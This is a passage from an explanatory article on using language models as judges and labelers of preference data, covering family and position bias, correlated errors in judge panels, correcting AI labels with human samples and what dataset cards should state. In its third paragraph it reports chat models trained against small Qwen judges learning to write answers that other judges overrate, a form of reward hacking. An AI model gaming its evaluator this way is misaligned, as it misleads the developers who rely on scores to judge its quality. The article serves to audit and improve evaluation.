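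The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* makes a similar distinction for search systems. Human assessors also rate search results higher after an LLM judge reorders them. But if the same judge also evaluates the system, its score becomes unreliable.

The problem also arises when a model writes the test. *RankJudge* (2026) ranks 21 models by how well they judge pairs of conversations. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the conversations instead of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh place and Opus 4.7 rose from 11th to third. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first both times. *PADMÉ* (2026), which tests judges on records of AI agents at work, found no systematic advantage for models that judged their own records. Accuracy differed mostly because some agents' records were harder for all the judges. The 25 judges averaged 74.9 percent accuracy on one agent's records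 and 65.1 percent on another's.

An unrelated judge can also give a misleadingly high score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train chat models against small Qwen judges that had learned from gpt-oss-120b's ratings. When the Qwen judges scored answers without reasoning first, their scores kept rising during training while gpt-oss-120b's began to fall. When they reasoned first, gpt-oss-120b's scores rose too, but some of the chat models had learned to write answers that it overrated. GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, also overrated these answers, and one 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached a win rate of about 90 percent on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts.

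## Keeping labeler and evaluator independent

An unrelated evaluator removes one source of inflated scores but can still be wrong, as GPT-4.1 was about the Llama model trained against Qwen judges. Anyone who builds or audits a preference dataset needs to know how the models involved are related and how far their verdicts differ from people's. Good records and a careful choice of models help with the first, but measuring the second requires human labels.

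### Record every model and its ancestry

The record should cover all four jobs and also the model in training, which may already have learned from one of the others. For Zephyr, it would look like this:

| Role | Model | Known tie to the evaluator, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt writer | People and OpenAI models | OpenAI models wrote about 31 percent of UltraFeedback's prompts |
| Generator | 17 models | GPT-4 is one of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo comes from the same developer, and at least seven others learned from OpenAI models' text |
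| Labeler | GPT-4 | Same model |
| Model in training | Mistral 7B after SFT on UltraChat | GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the SFT data |

Some ties can't be found this way. Mistral AI has not disclosed Mistral 7B's training data, so outsiders can't tell how much chatbot text it contained. Even a developer may not know, because web pages now contain a lot of text by other companies' models. An "unrelated" model is therefore one with no known relation, and the record should say "unknown" where a developer hasn't disclosed the training data. Classifiers that identify a student's teacher from its writing can reveal some hidden ties, but only if the teacher is among the candidates they test for.

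The record also needs exact model versions and dates, because companies can change a closed model without notice. For this reason, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) list each judge's version and call dates in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* and release the judges' raw output.

### Choose an unrelated evaluator and judge both orders

The evaluator should come from a different developer than the generator and the labeler, and it shouldn't have been trained on their output. If no candidate meets every condition, it makes sense to rule out relatives of the generator first, because in the preference leakage experiments, judges favored models trained on a related model's written answers far more than models trained on its labels. The choice of opponent also matters, because a GPT judge that compares a new model with GPT-4 Turbo may favor GPT-4 Turbo.

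Each pair should go to the judge in both orders. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found negligible position bias in current models, but tested them on pairs of identical responses, where a tie is the obvious verdict. The choice is harder when the responses differ, and in the study of family preference by Awuni and colleagues, judges changed 55 percent of their verdicts when the answers swapped places.

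Running the same comparison again doesn't reveal this problem. The first recommendation in Google's October 2026 guidance on auditing LLM judges is to score the same output several times and look for large swings (Lagonsin, 2026, *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*). This catches vague instructions and random variation, but a judge that always picks the first answer would pass because its verdict never changes. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges with about 541,000 judgments and found that judges with repeatable verdicts can still have severe position bias.

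Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, add the effect of position to the Bradley-Terry model:

p(A beats B) = sigmoid(s(A) − s(B) + b) if the judge sees A first

p(A beats B) = sigmoid(s(A) − s(B) − b) if the judge sees B first

Here s is the judge's score for each answer without the position effect, and b is how strongly that judge favors the first position. If A scores one point more than B and b is 1.5, the judge picks A 92 percent of the time when A comes first and 38 percent when it comes second. The average is 65 percent, but without the position effect it would be sigmoid(1), or 73 percent. Averaging the two orders therefore picks the right winner but understates the difference. That is good enough for deciding which response to label as chosen, but fitting b gives a more accurate estimate of how much better one model is than another.

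A project that can't judge every pair in both orders can still estimate b from a few pairs judged both ways. Cai and colleagues tested this with five order-sensitive judges, swapping only 5 percent of the pairs. A pooled fit that ignored order became much worse at predicting human votes, while their method stayed stable. The method corrects overall scores but doesn't show which individual labels are wrong, so judging every pair in both orders is still better for training data.

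### What a panel of judges adds

A panel with one judge from each family can cancel family preference among models from those families. If each of four judges gives its own family's answers 8 extra points, a little more than the average lift that Awuni and colleagues measured, each family gains 2 points in the panel's average. Comparisons among the four families are then fair, but a model from a fifth family looks 2 points worse than it should against them. Leaving out any judge related to either model in a comparison avoids this bias.

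A panel can't cancel mistakes that its judges share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The majority choice of 100 people counted as the right answer. Kohli then calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

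Here k is the number of judges, and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine independent votes if their errors are unrelated, and as one if they always make the same errors. The measured correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

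The majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of the items. Kohli estimates that it would have been right on about 94 percent if the judges' errors had been independent. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11 percent of that gap, even with access to the right answers. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time. On RewardBench, where judges choose between two responses as they do in preference data, the panel was worth 2.0 independent votes.

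A panel can still help a developer who has no human labels. Kohli stresses that the best single judge matched or beat the panel on all three sets of sentences, with 84.2 percent against 77.7 in the clearest case. But the best judge was Qwen3 32B on one set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another, and identifying it requires human labels. On the first set, the nine judges averaged 67.5 percent, so a developer without those labels would gain 4.5 points on average by using the panel instead of a randomly chosen judge. This fits Yeh and Li's result, in which the best cleaning method was a majority vote of six reward models.

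Judges can also agree with each other because they share a taste that people don't have. Mukherjee and colleagues examined this with answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Five judges and three people rated each answer, and the table shows the average correlation between two raters:

| What they rated | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
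| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two qualities, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58 and 66 percent of the level between people. Anyone who measured only agreement between judges would conclude that they were as reliable as people. On task quality, which depends on requirements a rater can check, the judges' agreement with people was 88 percent of the human level.

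Averaging several judges helped more than the emphasis in Mukherjee and colleagues' paper suggests. They report their results as angles, which are converted to correlations here. For linguistic acceptability, a single judge had a correlation of about 0.25 with the average of two people, and a panel of five had 0.38. The estimated limit for a panel of any size was 0.40, compared with 0.43 for a third person. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no panel of these judges would match a person on the two subjective qualities, but that limit is extrapolated from five judges and the remaining gap is small. On task quality, two judges were enough to match a person.

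The same study found no family preference on a separate set of health questions. Judges' ratings of answers from their own family differed from other judges' ratings by at most 0.035 standard deviations. This is weak evidence against the family preference that other studies measured, because the test covered only two families of answer writers, Sarvam and Qwen, and used scores for single answers instead of comparisons. The judges' scores also had an average correlation of only 0.18 with each other on these questions, so they may have been too noisy to show a preference. In each of the three pairs of judges with the most similar scores, the two judges came from different developers, so choosing judges from different developers doesn't guarantee that their judgments will be independent.

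This limits a Google recommendation, reported by Lagonsin, to run at least two models on the same output and use their consensus to spot problems without immediate human review. Disagreement between judges is a good reason to look at a pair, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the label is right.

### Check the labels against a human sample

A few hundred human labels can show how good the judge is if the pairs are a random sample of the dataset. If two people label each pair separately, the sample also shows how often people disagree. Part of the sample can help improve the judge's instructions, but the rest should stay unused until the final test. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* similarly recommends refining the prompt until the judge matches people, then testing it on new inputs.

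The percentage of matching verdicts isn't enough to establish a judge's accuracy, because a judge that accepts everything will look accurate if most answers are acceptable. Google's guidance therefore recommends measures that correct for chance, such as Cohen's κ. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a study from the National University of Singapore, all 14 models recognized valid feedback more than 96 percent of the time but were too ready to accept invalid feedback. Even in ordinary tests, correcting for chance lowered agreement by 34 to 41 points in the study by Norman and colleagues.

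### Correct the AI labels with the same sample

The human sample can also correct the labeler's bias. Take 10,000 invented pairs, each with a long and a short answer of similar quality. The AI labeler picks the long answer in 6,000 of them, or 60 percent. People then label a random 500 of these pairs:

| | People pick the long answer | People pick the short answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI picks the long answer | 235 | 70 |
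| AI picks the short answer | 20 | 175 |

In this sample, the AI picked the long answer 305 times (61 percent) and people picked it 255 times (51 percent). The estimated bias is 10 points, and subtracting it from the result for all 10,000 pairs gives

corrected share = 60 − (61 − 51) = 50 percent

The corrected share has a margin of error of about 3.7 points, compared with 4.4 points for the 500 human labels alone. The AI labels therefore add about as much precision as 220 more human labels would. The benefit depends on how often the AI agrees with people, which is 82 percent here. If they agreed on only 74 percent of pairs, with the same overall bias, the margin would be 4.4 points and the AI labels would add no precision. Agreement is often that low. In the budget study by Banerjee and colleagues, the two researchers agreed with their LLM evaluator on 66 to 78 percent of pairs.

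Xia and colleagues apply the same subtraction to DPO:

corrected loss = average of ℓ(AI label) over the AI-labeled pairs − average of w · [ℓ(AI label) − ℓ(human label)] over the human-labeled pairs

Here ℓ is the DPO loss for a pair with the given label. The term in brackets is zero when the two labels agree. When they differ, the formula subtracts the loss for the AI label and adds the loss for the human label. With 10,000 AI labels and 500 human ones, each of these corrections has 20 times the weight of an ordinary pair, because each human-labeled pair represents 20 pairs. Mixing the human labels into the dataset would give them no extra weight.

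The weight w is needed when the human-labeled pairs come from a different dataset from the AI-labeled pairs. It is higher for responses that the AI-labeled dataset's generator is more likely to write than the models behind the human-labeled set are. If the human-labeled pairs are drawn at random from the AI-labeled dataset, w is 1 and doesn't need to be estimated.

The method assumes that people's choices are the right target and that the human-labeled pairs cover the same kinds of prompts and responses as the rest. It can't remove a bias that people share, or one that appears only in a type of task missing from the sample. The DPO version also relies on the Bradley-Terry model. For a pair with conflicting labels, the correction keeps lowering the loss as the model separates the two responses further, whereas the ordinary DPO loss levels off. A model could therefore memorize a few dozen disagreements,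 so the developer needs to test it on pairs it hasn't seen.

Xia and colleagues tested the correction on summaries, with a small Qwen judge that they had deliberately biased toward long ones. They had no new human labels and used the choices of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 as a substitute. Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna then compared the trained models' summaries with reference summaries:

| Share of pairs with Haiku's labels | DPO on mixed labels, Haiku judging | Corrected DPO, Haiku judging | DPO on mixed labels, GPT judging | Corrected DPO, GPT judging |
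|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 67.1 | 69.5 | 69.5 | 69.9 |
| 10 percent | 67.9 | 73.4 | 70.3 | 72.5 |
| 20 percent | 71.8 | 74.6 | 71.9 | 74.1 |

Training on Haiku's labels alone gave win rates of 81.6 percent with Haiku as judge and 77.2 percent with GPT, so the correction closed only part of the gap. The gains were also smaller when GPT judged. Relabeling 5 percent of the pairs raised the win rate by 2.4 points with Haiku as judge but by 0.4 with GPT, which is well within the margin of error. Haiku is the right judge of whether the model learned Haiku's preferences, but GPT's verdicts are better evidence of whether the summaries improved in general, because GPT had no part in the training.

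Ranking finished models can take fewer human votes when they are combined with scores from AI judges. Cai and colleagues first estimate the scores that many judges have in common, then use human votes to adjust them. Ranking the 20 models in their Chatbot Arena data from human votes alone requires estimating 19 score differences. If the judges' shared scores are right except for their scale, the votes only have to determine that scale, which is one number. With 21 judges, the method came close to the human ranking even with few votes, whereas a ranking from human votes alone could be calculated in every trial only once there were 800 votes.

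That advantage depends on the judges being right about the order. When Cai and colleagues used only 2,000 LLM judgments, more human votes hardly improved the version that kept the judges' scores fixed, but they kept improving the version that let votes change those scores. Neither version corrects individual labels, so the method is useful for evaluating models but not for repairing a preference dataset.

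### What better instructions can do

Changing the judge's instructions is cheaper than collecting human labels, but the results vary widely from one judge to another. Soumik compared nine strategies, including a plain prompt as the baseline, with five judges. One strategy asks the judge to reason before its verdict. Another presents the answers in both orders and records a tie if the verdict changes. The "combined" strategy uses both orders, asks for reasoning, and has the judge score five criteria. The table shows the change in agreement with human labels, in percentage points:

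| Judge | MT-Bench: reasoning | MT-Bench: both orders | MT-Bench: combined | LLMBar: reasoning | LLMBar: both orders | LLMBar: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +7.3 | +0.8 | +11.5 | +13.0 | −4.0 | +4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +2.0 | +4.7 | +7.5 | +3.0 | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +3.0 | +4.5 | +4.0 | −6.5 | −13.0 |
| GPT-4o | +0.4 | +1.5 | +0.7 | +3.0 | −11.1 | −8.1 |
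| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.2 | +0.7 | −0.5 | 0.0 | −7.5 | −7.0 |

The MT-Bench test used 400 pairs of answers to ordinary requests. With the combined strategy, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0 percent agreement, the highest in the study, for about a tenth of a cent per pair. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5 percent for about 1.5 cents per pair. Claude had started lowest, at 58.0 percent, while the others started between 63.5 and 66.0 percent. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, no strategy made a clear difference.

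LLMBar contains pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially attractive. On this test, judging each pair in both orders reduced agreement for all five judges. Soumik attributes this to the rule for ties. A verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie, and a tie is always wrong on this test. Soumik therefore advises against using both orders for such tasks. This advice is less convincing for preference data, because a developer can drop the tied pairs, which makes the dataset smaller but doesn't add a wrong label.

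A judge that agrees with people more often can still be biased. Soumik had the judges compare answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and lists. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the formatted answer minus the share in which it picked the plain one. It ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 30 of these pairs, two people picked the formatted answer 57 percent of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o picked it 73 to 97 percent of the time.

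Asking for reasoning lowered the formatting bias from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the combined strategy, which had raised Claude's agreement with people by 11.5 points, also raised its formatting bias to 0.73. A developer who chose a prompt by agreement rate alone would pick this one, and training could then magnify the bias. Soumik recommends putting both answers in the same format before judging them. No strategy reduced the preference for long answers in every judge.

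Google also recommends giving each criterion, such as accuracy or tone, to a separate evaluator, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy. Instructions seem less effective against favoritism toward related models. In the preference leakage study, warning the judge about this bias didn't help, and contextual calibration, which needs separate examples, was the only method that reduced it much.

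### What a dataset card should state

A dataset card is the page that describes a public dataset to its users. The costs below are for 10,000 pairs and use the prices already mentioned:

| What to state | Cost of obtaining it |
|---|---|
| Every model in the four jobs, with its version, the dates of use and its known ancestry, and "unknown" where its developer hasn't disclosed the training data | Staff time |
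| The labeling prompt, every original score, and how often the verdict changed with the order | About $10 with Gemini 2.5 Flash or $150 with Claude Sonnet 4, using the combined strategy |
| For a panel, each judge's separate votes and the correlation of their errors on the human sample | Another set of labels for each judge; in Kohli's panel, five of the nine judges provided 90 percent of the effective votes |
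| How the human sample was drawn, who labeled it, and how often people agreed with each other and with the AI, corrected for chance | $300 to $1,300 for two labels on each of 500 pairs, at 30 cents to $1.30 per label |
| The estimated bias toward length, formatting and related models, and any correction | No more human labels for length and formatting; verdicts from judges of other families for the bias toward related models |

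The card should also name the evaluators to avoid. For UltraFeedback, these are GPT-4, other OpenAI models, and any judge trained on their answers or ratings.
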